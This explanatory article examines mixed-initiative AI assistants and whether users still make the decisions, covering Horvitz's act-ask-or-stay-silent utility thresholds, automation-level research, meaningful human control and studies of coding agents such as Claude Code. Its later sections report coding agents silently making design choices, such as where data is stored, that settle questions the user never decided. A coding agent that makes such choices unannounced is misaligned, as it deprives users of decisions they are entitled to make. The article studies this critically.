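# Mixed-Initiative AI Assistants and Whether People Still Make the Decisions

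## What is a mixed-initiative interface, and what makes someone the real decision maker?

A mixed-initiative interface is a computer system in which either the person or the software can start an action, make a suggestion or ask a question. Satellite navigation in a car is an example. The driver enters a destination and the program draws a route. If the program finds a faster road during the trip, it may propose the change or simply switch to it. The driver can accept the new route, or ignore it and turn off towards the coast for the view, and the program then recalculates. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) uses navigation to show how this arrangement goes wrong. The system can mistake a scenic detour for an inefficient route and redirect a driver who chose it deliberately.

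Much office, technical and medical work now uses mixed-initiative interfaces. A copilot suggests or completes pieces of a document or program while a person works on it. A coding agent takes one instruction and carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files and running commands. Clinical decision support advises a doctor or nurse on diagnosis, tests or treatment. A person's name still goes on the essay, code or prescription, but it is an open question whether that person made the decisions behind it.

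The idea drew new interest in the 1990s, during an argument about how people should work with computers. One side favoured direct manipulation, in which the person does everything by acting on visible objects, such as dragging a file into a folder, and the other favoured software agents that act on a user's behalf. Shneiderman and Maes debated the two approaches on stage in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who coined "direct manipulation" in 1982, called responsibility the central issue, arguing that people who feel in control of a predictable system are willing to answer for what they do with it. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate, as they already do to travel agents.

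In 1999, Marti Hearst introduced *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, and described mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which the human and the computer each contribute what they do best at the most suitable time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which Horvitz published the same year, describes a working example called LookOut. It scanned each email the user opened for signs of a meeting and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. Depending on that estimate, it waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft entry filled in. When LookOut could not work out the day, it showed the whole week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz reasoned that a program unsure of someone's goal should do less and get it right.

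### How much happens between two judgements

The granularity of assistance measures how much work the assistant does between one point where the person can judge that work and the next.

| Size of step | Example | What the person can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Word or line | A phone keyboard offers the next word; a copilot offers the rest of a line of code | Each small addition as it appears |
| Sentence | An email program proposes a one-sentence reply to an invitation | One complete statement |
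| Paragraph or function | A copilot drafts the opening of a report, or a function (a named block of code that does one job) | A finished block, with many choices already inside it |
| Plan | An assistant lists the steps by which it would move a website to a new server | The approach, before the work exists |
| Whole task | A coding agent receives a bug report and returns a repair spread over several files | The end result |

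The granularity of help, meaning how much the assistant does at a time, is separate from who initiates it, as an experiment by Luo and colleagues shows. They gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles in which the player must clear a path for a red car. Some participants pressed a button whenever they wanted help and said how many moves the program should make. Others set the number of moves in advance, along with how long they had to be idle before the program stepped in unasked. In both groups, the program then played that many moves unless the person pressed a stop button. Each move cost five cents from a small budget, and each second cost one cent. The two groups performed about equally well, but the people with the timer had a better opinion of the AI. That opinion doesn't settle who solved the puzzle, because a player who buys five moves at a time has chosen fewer of the moves than a player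 who buys one.

### Which part of the thinking the software takes over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that can be automated into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag an abnormal reading (gathering), combine several readings into a diagnosis (analysis), recommend a treatment (choice), or run the pump that delivers the drug (action). Each function can be more or less automatic, largely independently of the others, so a machine may produce the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the physician.

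These degrees are called levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the original ten-level scale in 1978. At the bottom, the human decides without the computer's help. At higher levels, the computer offers a selection of options or, further up, acts unless the human vetoes. At the top, it decides and acts alone. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) reworks the scale for generative AI and sorts the levels by who holds the right to decide. The human holds it when the AI offers many options, a few, or just one. The paper classes a "human in the loop" whose part is to approve or veto as a contributor to the AI's decision. This classification proves nothing by itself, but it contradicts the common assumption that whoever clicks "approve" is in charge.

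Moving up the levels has drawbacks as well as benefits, and the fullest attempt to measure them is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch. Her group pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on a task. "More automation" meant a higher level within a function, help with a later function, or both. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the group worked with rank orders and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. Across the studies, more automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. With more automation, people also tended to understand less of what was going on (−0.29), though their workload tended to fall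 too (−0.24).

The harm appeared to grow most when the software moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared software on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The group's explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, while people who are given a choice do not. This is plausible, but the data are thin. Judging by the study-by-study figures, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on two results. The meta-analysis also found no safe middle level of automation below which people got the benefits without the harm.

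Researchers also dispute whether any of this holds for skilled people doing real work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and concluded that support for the trade-off is weak in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had not properly tested the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Their objection has some merit, because all but four of the 18 pooled experiments used students. The trade-off looks reasonably secure for novices on simulated tasks but unsettled for experts. None of the 18 experiments involved an assistant that writes prose or code, so only studies of those assistants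 can show whether the trade-off applies to them.

The breakdowns in these experiments were mostly obvious, because the automation stopped and someone had to take over. A confident wrong answer from an assistant is harder to notice. Automation bias is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow automated advice or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. A pharmacist who dispenses a wrong dose because the system recommended it makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared makes an error of omission. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley called these "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997, and they traced both monitoring failures and biased decisions to misuse.

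Both terms depend on whether the advice was correct, so they are poor guides to who decided. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100 and its user accepts everything without exercising any judgement, the user is also right 95 times and counts as over-relying only five times.

### Meaningful human control

The most careful account of what that user lacks comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments there converged on the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. But nobody could say in detail what the principle required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a theory of it, meant to apply also to self-driving cars and other automated systems.

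Being "in the loop" is not enough to make someone the real decision maker. A person can be present and able to affect the machine while their whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even a deliberate act may not be enough if the person has no idea what the system can really do. A legal duty of human oversight therefore settles little until someone specifies what the overseer must be able to do.

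Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace mere presence with two necessary conditions. The first is tracking. The system, together with the people who operate it, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They test for this by considering what would have happened if the circumstances had been different, a method they borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system must register children at the target if they are there and not otherwise, and its behaviour must change if the commander's reasons change. Good results alone do not show tracking. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but was found to be relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

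The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that same person to account for it. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, yet is answerable for having chosen to drink before driving. Tracing can also fail to reach anyone. In the paper's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) treats avoiding such "responsibility gaps" as the purpose of the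 concept.

Under this theory, a person can have meaningful control and still produce a bad outcome, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. The person in control also need not be the user. An AI assistant may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and the people who understand it may work at the company that built it. The assistant is then under human control, even though the person whose name is on the work may have had very little control over it.

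### Four tests

Asking about that person in particular requires narrower versions of the two conditions. Four questions cover most of what matters, and the answer to each is a matter of degree.

1. Can the person refuse or change the outcome? This is the minimum that "in the loop" promises, and it depends on time as well as on buttons. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, separates the case in which someone sees a failure but has no real chance to stop it from the case in which they try to stop it and the attempt does not work. Both are ways to fail here.

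2. Do they understand what they are accepting? This is the tracing condition applied to the user. It does not call for a grasp of the software's inner workings, only of what the suggestion amounts to, what will follow from it and roughly how far the assistant can be relied on.

3. Would a different judgement of theirs have changed the result? This comes from tracking, and it is easy to confuse with the power to refuse. The theory of responsibility on which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build, by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, has a helpful case. An agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs rescuing and agrees that he ought to go out. The door is not locked, but his reasons do not move him. A reviewer who approves whatever arrives, whatever they think of it, is in a similar state.

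4. Can they notice an error? Tracking also demands a response to the facts, and a person can respond only to facts that reach them. A doctor may understand a recommended dose completely and still have no way to see that the software used another patient's weight.

An accident during the debate between Shneiderman and Maes shows how much the answers can differ. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat used that camera to photograph the two of them as they spoke, and most of the slides came back out of focus. The camera focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat did not know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster behind the speakers and left them blurred.

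Wexelblat passes the first test because he could have aimed elsewhere or put the camera down. He fails the second because he did not know how the camera chose its focus. Shneiderman knew, but he was on stage. Wexelblat fails the third because his view that the speakers were the subject had no effect on the focus. He would have brought home the same slides if he had cared only about the poster. He fails the fourth because the camera gave him no adequate sign of the mistake and the slides came later. Shneiderman afterwards divided the blame among himself, for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat, as its direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer, for the poor feedback.

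## How should an assistant choose between acting, asking and staying silent?

Wexelblat's camera focused on something every time he pressed the button, no matter how little information it had about what he wanted to photograph. LookOut, the calendar assistant that Horvitz described in 1999, could act, ask a question or do nothing. Horvitz treated the choice as a decision made under uncertainty about what the user wants, and researchers still start from his method to decide when software should intervene.

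LookOut ran a text classifier on the header, subject and body of each email to estimate the probability that the user had a particular goal. Horvitz writes this probability as p(G|E), where G is the goal and E is the evidence, or p for short. A high p doesn't justify acting by itself, because a wrong action may do more harm than a right one does good. So he also gives each outcome a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. There are four outcomes, since the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't.

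### The thresholds

Take some invented numbers. If the user wants an appointment, a draft that opens by itself is worth 1. Silence is worth 0.4, because the user can still open the calendar by hand. If the user doesn't want one, silence is worth 1 and an unwanted calendar window 0.2. The program can't tell which case it is in, so it weights each score by its probability to get an expected utility:

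- Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p
- Silence: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

As p rises, acting gets better and silence gets worse. The two are equally good when p is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57, a threshold Horvitz calls p*. The 0.8 is the harm of an unwanted action compared with silence (1 minus 0.2). The 1.4 is that harm plus the 0.6 that a wanted action gains over silence. If the harm and the gain were equal, the threshold would be one half.

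The threshold for acting depends on the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive to someone deep in another task. If that window's value falls from 0.2 to 0, the program should wait until p reaches about 0.63. A rushed user loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 when the user wants the appointment, since they get it after a short delay, and 0.7 when they don't, since saying no is less trouble than closing a window. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of asking is 0.7 + 0.1p.

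| Chance that the user wants an appointment | Silence | Asking | Acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.44 | Silence |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 | Asking |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.92 | Acting |

The assistant should stay silent when p is below about 0.43, ask when p is between there and about 0.71, and act when p is higher. At 0.6, it would have acted if it had no way to ask. But if questions annoy people enough, the assistant should never ask. In this example, that is the case when a needless question is worth less than about 0.47.

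An assistant also needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer its question. LookOut treated silence as a no. It waited, longer if the user was likely to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. In an emergency, silence is better treated as a reason to act. *AI as Design Material*, a set of university lecture slides by Mutlu, gives the example of the Apple Watch, which asks a person who seems to have fallen whether they are all right and calls for help if they don't answer within 60 seconds. Doing nothing is very bad if the person is injured, so even a fairly low probability of injury is enough to justify the call.

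### What the utilities leave out

The scores measure only how smoothly the appointment gets made. People who keep receiving finished work may also lose practice or stop feeling that the result is theirs. We can represent that loss by lowering the value of a correct action from 1 to 0.9. Acting is then worth 0.2 + 0.7p, which is more than asking is worth only when p is above about 0.83. An assistant that is 80% sure would have acted under the original scores but now asks. The shift is large because acting on a correct guess originally scored only 0.2 more than asking. If the value drops to 0.8, the assistant should act without asking only if it is certain.

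This calculation assumes that asking preserves whatever acting takes away. That may be true of ownership, since someone who says yes has at least made a choice, but it is doubtful for practice, because someone who says yes and receives a finished draft hasn't practised anything. If a correct offer also loses 0.1, asking is worth 0.7 whatever p is. The threshold for acting then falls back to 0.71, and the threshold for asking rises from 0.43 to 0.5. An assistant meant to protect someone's skill should therefore stay silent more often, or offer a smaller piece of the work, rather than just ask more questions.

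The formula does not supply the 0.1. Effects on skill and authorship count only if someone includes them in the utilities, and Horvitz's examples of what should change these scores are attention, screen space and hurry. The loss of skill is also easy to miss because the program judges one email at a time, and each lost chance to practise does almost no harm, even though a thousand of them may add up to losing the skill.

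It therefore matters a lot who sets the numbers. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that choosing a threshold also implicitly chooses utilities. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, a user who doesn't let the assistant act when p is below 0.9 has implicitly valued a correct unrequested action at about 0.86.

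### When the estimate is wrong

The rule works well only if its estimate of p is accurate. Horvitz initially trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. In a real inbox, perhaps one message in ten concerns a meeting. Unless someone corrects for the difference, a score of 0.75 from a classifier that was accurate on the training mix corresponds to a true probability of only 0.25. The assistant would then act, with an expected utility of 0.4, when silence would have had an expected utility of 0.85, and the user would have to keep closing unwanted windows.

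LookOut kept learning from its user's email, which could reduce such errors, but the user had to put up with them in the meantime. Errors are harder to notice when an assistant wrongly stays silent, because the user sees no sign of the missing help. LookOut partly addressed this in manual mode, where it could show a red check mark whenever it would have acted. The user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done.

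Even an accurate p covers only what the user wants. A coding agent may know which bug to fix but not whether another program depends on the faulty code. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty. The agent asks the user when different readings of the goal would lead to different actions, and looks for evidence with its own tools when the goal is clear but the right action isn't. This seems sensible, since the user may know less about the state of the code than the agent could find out.

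*Value of Information* (2026) extends the choice to whole conversations. At each turn, the agent either asks another question or commits to an action, and it subtracts a total penalty for its questions from the value of the result. Someone must still decide how much to value a good result and a minute of the user's time.

### The principles that concern control

The utility calculation is one of twelve design principles in Horvitz's paper. Several of the others are about leaving the user in charge:

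- People should be able to start or stop the service directly. LookOut's icon was always on the screen, and users could dismiss the assistant with "go away".
- The program should ask when it is uncertain about a goal that matters, but count the cost of bothering someone needlessly.
- Wrong guesses should be cheap to reject, and an offer should expire if the user ignores it.
- Users should be able to complete or correct the result. LookOut filled in an appointment but left the user to edit and save it.

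Doing less when uncertain is also a control principle, because an assistant that only opens the calendar to the right week leaves the user to choose the day. Mutlu also counts memory of recent interactions and continued learning among the control principles, reasoning that people teach a system by using it. Learning is a doubtful fit, because a program that adapts to someone's habits may suit them better but may also start acting more often without anyone having decided that it should.

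These principles do more to help users refuse or change an outcome than to help them understand it. None of the twelve requires the program to explain its guess, so a user could have all of these controls and still save an appointment for a plausible but wrong date.

### Help on request or help on a timer

The puzzle experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close to testing thresholds that users set for themselves, because players in the timer group chose how long they could be idle before help arrived. A second group had a button, and a third had no AI. Each group had 22 people, who solved up to five puzzles in the main part of the study and started each puzzle with a budget of three dollars.

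Afterwards, the players with AI rated it on seven-point scales. The timer group rated its helpfulness 5.0 on average, against 4.1 in the button group, and the quality and sufficiency of its help 4.8, against 3.8. Neither difference was statistically significant (p-values of 0.097 and 0.063) until the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got in the puzzles. That adjustment is unreliable because help and progress both came after the random assignment, so the timer could have affected either. Ratings of the AI's competence, interpretability and teamwork did not differ significantly. The preference for timed help is worth studying further, but it isn't established.

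The help was also unusually reliable, because the "AI" was a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution. Players never had to reject a bad move they hadn't asked for. Even so, players with AI got no further on average than those without it, and the timer group finished with less of its budget left than the group without help.

The players without AI differed in the help they said they would have liked. Ten of the 12 who planned ahead preferred help on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help triggered by failed attempts. A single set of default utilities would therefore serve some of them badly. The players also thought a player should control more than 80% of the moves to feel a sense of accomplishment.

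### Assistants that interrupt programmers

Programming is a harder test because the suggestions can be wrong and the work takes concentration. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers each used three versions of a coding assistant. One responded only to prompts, one also offered unrequested help, and the third did both and showed where in the code it was working. The two versions that offered unrequested help made the programmers more efficient than the prompt-only one but disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the assistant showed where it was working.

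The assistant sometimes treated a pause as a need for help when the programmer was thinking, and the interruption broke the programmer's train of thought. In Horvitz's terms, idle time is weak evidence about the user's goal. Some participants also felt less ownership of the code and understood it less well.

In a larger experiment, *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that students completed 12–18% more tasks with proactive help. Each of the 65 students spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. The standard versions waited for five idle seconds and offered help at most every 20 seconds, except after an error, when they responded at once. Some of the gain may have come from the proactive assistants' access to the student's code, which the ordinary one lacked. A more persistent version, which cut the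 20-second wait to five and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, also raised output but halved the share of students who preferred it to ordinary chat. Tuning an assistant only for completed tasks would therefore not rule out that version.

The timing of an offer also matters. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers used a proactive assistant from the software company JetBrains for five working days. The assistant made 229 offers to improve the quality of their code. Developers took up 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, when a programmer records a finished piece of work. They took up 31% of the offers that came just after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One developer said such offers felt "like advertisement".

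This was not a clean test of timing, because the content of the help also differed and the number of active users fell from 18 to eight over the five days. But offering help after a commit also helps developers keep control, because they have already worked out a solution and can compare the suggestion with it, just as a doctor who sees AI advice only after making a diagnosis can compare the two.

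Kuo and colleagues also found that developers responded faster to proactive suggestions (45.4 seconds on average) than to ones they had requested (101.4 seconds). The researchers think this suggests that the proactive suggestions fitted the developers' thinking, but it might equally mean that the developers checked them less. The timing stopped when someone accepted or copied the code, so it didn't measure how well they understood it. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions reliable.

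The same doubt applies to acceptance rates, which designers often use as a stand-in for usefulness. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) varied the pause before a code suggestion appeared. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions with no delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to the developer. Rejections of suggestions the developer hadn't read fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Only nine developers took part, and the three delay settings were tested one after another, so growing familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

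Most of the gain came from waiting about a second. The adaptive version shortened the wait when the developer had accepted more of the last minute's suggestions, to a minimum of 0.8 seconds while they were writing code. A drawback is that someone who accepts everything without reading it gets the next suggestion sooner and has less time to think of their own.

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, propose a version of Horvitz's rule for coding agents. The agent would notify the developer, ask a question, draft a change or stay silent, choosing whichever has the highest expected usefulness after subtracting the disruption it would cause. It would adjust its estimates to each developer's responses. They have not tested the proposal, but they did compare the public documentation of five existing coding agents. Most of these agents could start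 work on a schedule or in response to an event. None had documentation describing a meaningful calculation of the disruption caused by interrupting, or silence as an explicit choice. The companies may do such calculations privately, but users can't adjust a threshold they don't know about. By contrast, LookOut, which Microsoft never released as a product, let users set both of its thresholds.

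## Which decisions do people still make when they work with AI?

LookOut made one small choice for each email, while a coding agent may make dozens after a single instruction, and its user may see only the result. The companies that run these agents record what people type and what the agent does next, so researchers can estimate how many of the choices people made themselves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the largest such estimate. The researchers analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic makes and that is built on its AI model Claude. About 235,000 people held these sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Anthropic summarises this as people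 deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. That is comforting if the important choices all fall under "what", so it matters how the researchers classified the decisions.

### How the classifier assigns a decision

A version of Claude, rather than a researcher, read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. Planning decisions concerned the goal, the general approach or the standard for being finished. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The same model then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave every session one percentage for planning and one for execution.

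Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that totals each day's sales and says to leave out refunds. Claude decides that the program should also email the total, writes it in Python and puts everything in one file. The classifier might list three planning decisions, two of them the owner's, and two execution decisions, both Claude's. The owner's share would be 67% of the planning decisions and 0% of the execution decisions.

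Every decision on the list counts equally, so the rule about refunds counts no more than the number of files. The classifier could also easily miss a default that neither the person nor the AI mentioned, which would leave it off the list. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions. That is a modest standard, but human labels may not be a better one, because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

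The 70% also applies only to sessions in which someone conversed with the agent. Anthropic left out automated uses, such as a program that calls Claude Code automatically, which make up a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer decisions in those uses.

### How much work one instruction sets off

A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In about 2% of sessions, the average was over 100 actions per prompt. The number of actions per prompt varied with who made the decisions and how much the user knew about the task.

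| Sessions | Average actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| All sessions | about 10 |
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | about 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | about 16 |
| User rated a novice at the task | about 5 |
| User rated an expert at the task | about 12 |

Claude also rated each person's expertise in the task, rather than in their job, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

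Claude carried out long chains of actions both for users who had handed over the planning and for users who knew the subject well. The second group may have given instructions precise enough for Claude to work longer without checking in. The number of actions Claude takes between instructions is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to who is deciding.

The gap between novices and experts also shrank when the researchers controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model. With these controls, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. Without them, the number of actions more than doubled from novice to expert.

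People with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjustment for similar differences between sessions. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate.

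This correlation could arise without expertise causing success. Experts may choose tasks that suit the agent better in ways the controls miss. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for some other reason could make its user look more knowledgeable. Knowing a subject plausibly helps people direct an agent, but we can't estimate from these figures how much teaching novices the subject would raise their success rate.

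### Who leads in ordinary conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found an even larger human role outside coding agents. Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford designed an analysis of 249,834 conversations on the Claude website, and Anthropic ran it. The researchers classified 72% of the conversations as "human leads, AI assists". In 18.2%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input.

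However, the category's name is somewhat misleading, because the classifier's instructions defined it as a task for which the AI "requires human input". A patient who describes their symptoms, answers every follow-up question and then does whatever the AI recommends has given a lot of input but made few decisions. This definition may explain why the AI-led share was only 4.9% for personal medical guidance but 58.7% for making slide presentations, since an AI can make slides from one prompt but needs patients to describe their symptoms.

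The researchers also did little to check the labels. For each feature they wanted to measure, they labelled ten conversations from another dataset by hand, then revised the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on those same ten.

How people used the answers is better evidence of control. Most often, they reworked them substantially. They used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks, but in only 13% of those about the highest-stakes tasks. On the highest-stakes tasks, though, people reworked answers less often than on the tier below (52% against 60%) and more often just asked for explanations (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that this means weaker oversight where it matters most. It could also mean that people took more care to understand advice before acting on it.

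### What survives into the finished code

A record of finished work can show whether people kept what the agent produced. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. They replayed the agent's edits in order and compared the result with the code the developer committed.

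Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. People chose not to keep most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in an earlier release of the data, from April 2026. The rise doesn't show that agents improved, because the number of projects more than tripled between releases and the mix of agents changed. The true survival rate is probably lower, since the dataset doesn't include sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely.

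The survival of an agent's code is also weak evidence that someone judged it to be good. In sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed lines, 65.0% of its code survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the person and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been closer to what users wanted in the first kind of session, or that those users may have checked it less carefully.

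Corrections are more direct evidence of which decisions people make. Claude Code users objected after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent asked them a question in only about 3% of turns. Users intervened often, but usually after the agent had made its choices. When a user reports that a page is still broken, for example, they judge the result but leave the agent to choose the repair.

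Some people did decide how the work was done. The most common kind of user in *SWE-chat* kept a steady goal and made detailed corrections to how the agent pursued it, so "AI decides how" is too simple even as a description.

The claim that people decide what to do also needs a qualification. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a separate analysis of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specified the task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. Many planning decisions may therefore be reactions to what the agent has already built. The user still makes these decisions, but the agent's first version has influenced which options come to mind.

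### When "how" settles "what"

An execution choice can also settle a planning question, which is a larger problem for the comforting view that people still make the decisions. Suppose the secretary of a tennis club asks a coding agent for a web page where members can book courts. The secretary specifies the courts, the opening hours and a limit of two bookings a week, and says the job is done when a new booking appears in the calendar. The agent saves the bookings in the web browser's own storage, which is free and needs no account. The secretary books a court, sees it in the calendar and is satisfied. But other members can't see the booking in their own browsers, so the agent has in effect decided that members won't share a calendar.

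The agent stored the court bookings in the browser, so they stay on one device. A member who opens the page on a phone sees an empty calendar and can book a court that is already taken. If the secretary clears the browser's data, the bookings made on that computer disappear. By choosing where to store the data, the agent also decided whether members share a calendar and how long bookings are kept, which are questions about what the page is for.

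The secretary could have made every planning decision on the list, by Anthropic's count, and the session could count as a success because the booking appeared as requested. But the secretary would have got the same program whether they wanted a shared calendar or a private notebook, so their judgement had no effect on that part of the result.

The example is invented, but agents do make choices like this. Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to software vendors, tested Claude Code with requests that named no tools. Its report *What Fable Actually Chooses* found that the most common answer to requests for a login system, though only nine of 44, was a home-made one that used browser storage. In one case the agent explained that Supabase, an outside service, needed an account and keys that only the user could create. It had chosen what it could finish alone, which may not be what the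 user needed. It also said that Supabase could replace its version later, so a user who read the explanation had a chance to object.

The user's wording can affect these choices too. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. One version kept its data in a simple file, another had no data store, and the third used a database. The prompts asked for somewhat different abilities, so some of this variation is reasonable, and the researchers offer the comparison only as an illustration. They are concerned that agents bundle such choices together and leave no record of the reasons.

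A working demonstration may not expose problems in a program's design. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave an agent a full list of features but no design guidance. In three trials, it delivered all the required functions but defaulted to a single data store shared by every part of the program. *Context Before Code* (2026) reports that, unless the prompt asked for them, generated code usually lacked checks on what each kind of user may do and rules to keep users' data separate. Those rules are more than a technical detail because they determine whether one customer can read another's records.

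A choice the user never sees settles a planning question only if the user would have wanted a say in it. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) defines an implicit assumption as something that the prompt doesn't state but the code acts on, where a different choice would also have satisfied the prompt but made the program behave differently. This definition covers the tennis club's storage, but also many differences that no user would care about.

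People can also give up that say on purpose. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a tool that shows users the decisions an agent is making. One participant said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Another, a designer who didn't code, dismissed its questions about an algorithm because she had deliberately left that layer to the agent. She made a real decision to delegate, but the tennis secretary didn't, because they didn't know that the choice of storage would affect who could see the bookings.

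### What transcripts cannot show

A transcript shows what people typed, which may be very different from what they considered. Someone who types "use a database" may have compared three alternatives or copied the phrase from a forum. Someone who answers "yes" to a plan may have studied it or may not have opened it. Anthropic's classifier has to attribute each decision to one side or the other, regardless of how much thought went into it. It can also give people too little credit, because a user who reads every line and silently agrees leaves the same transcript as one who reads nothing.

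Researchers can learn more by asking people about their work. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers add features to a system for managing conference papers. Then, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules their program followed. One wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let those users open the papers' PDF files. When programmers used Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the program, compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia, an experimental assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about the design and keeps a list of the answers.

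The tasks lasted only 25 minutes and used a program that someone else had written, so developers who work on their own projects for months may know their code better. How people review code probably matters too. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood the code less well than those who reviewed each file.

In a study by Kasibatla and colleagues, half of the programmers who worked with Claude Code voiced doubts about their design only when they had to describe it in the survey. One had approved the agent's plan without considering how access should change once a paper was submitted, but the session's transcript would show only the approval. "I was not careful enough to approve the plan," the programmer said.

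## Do programmers understand and check code they did not write?

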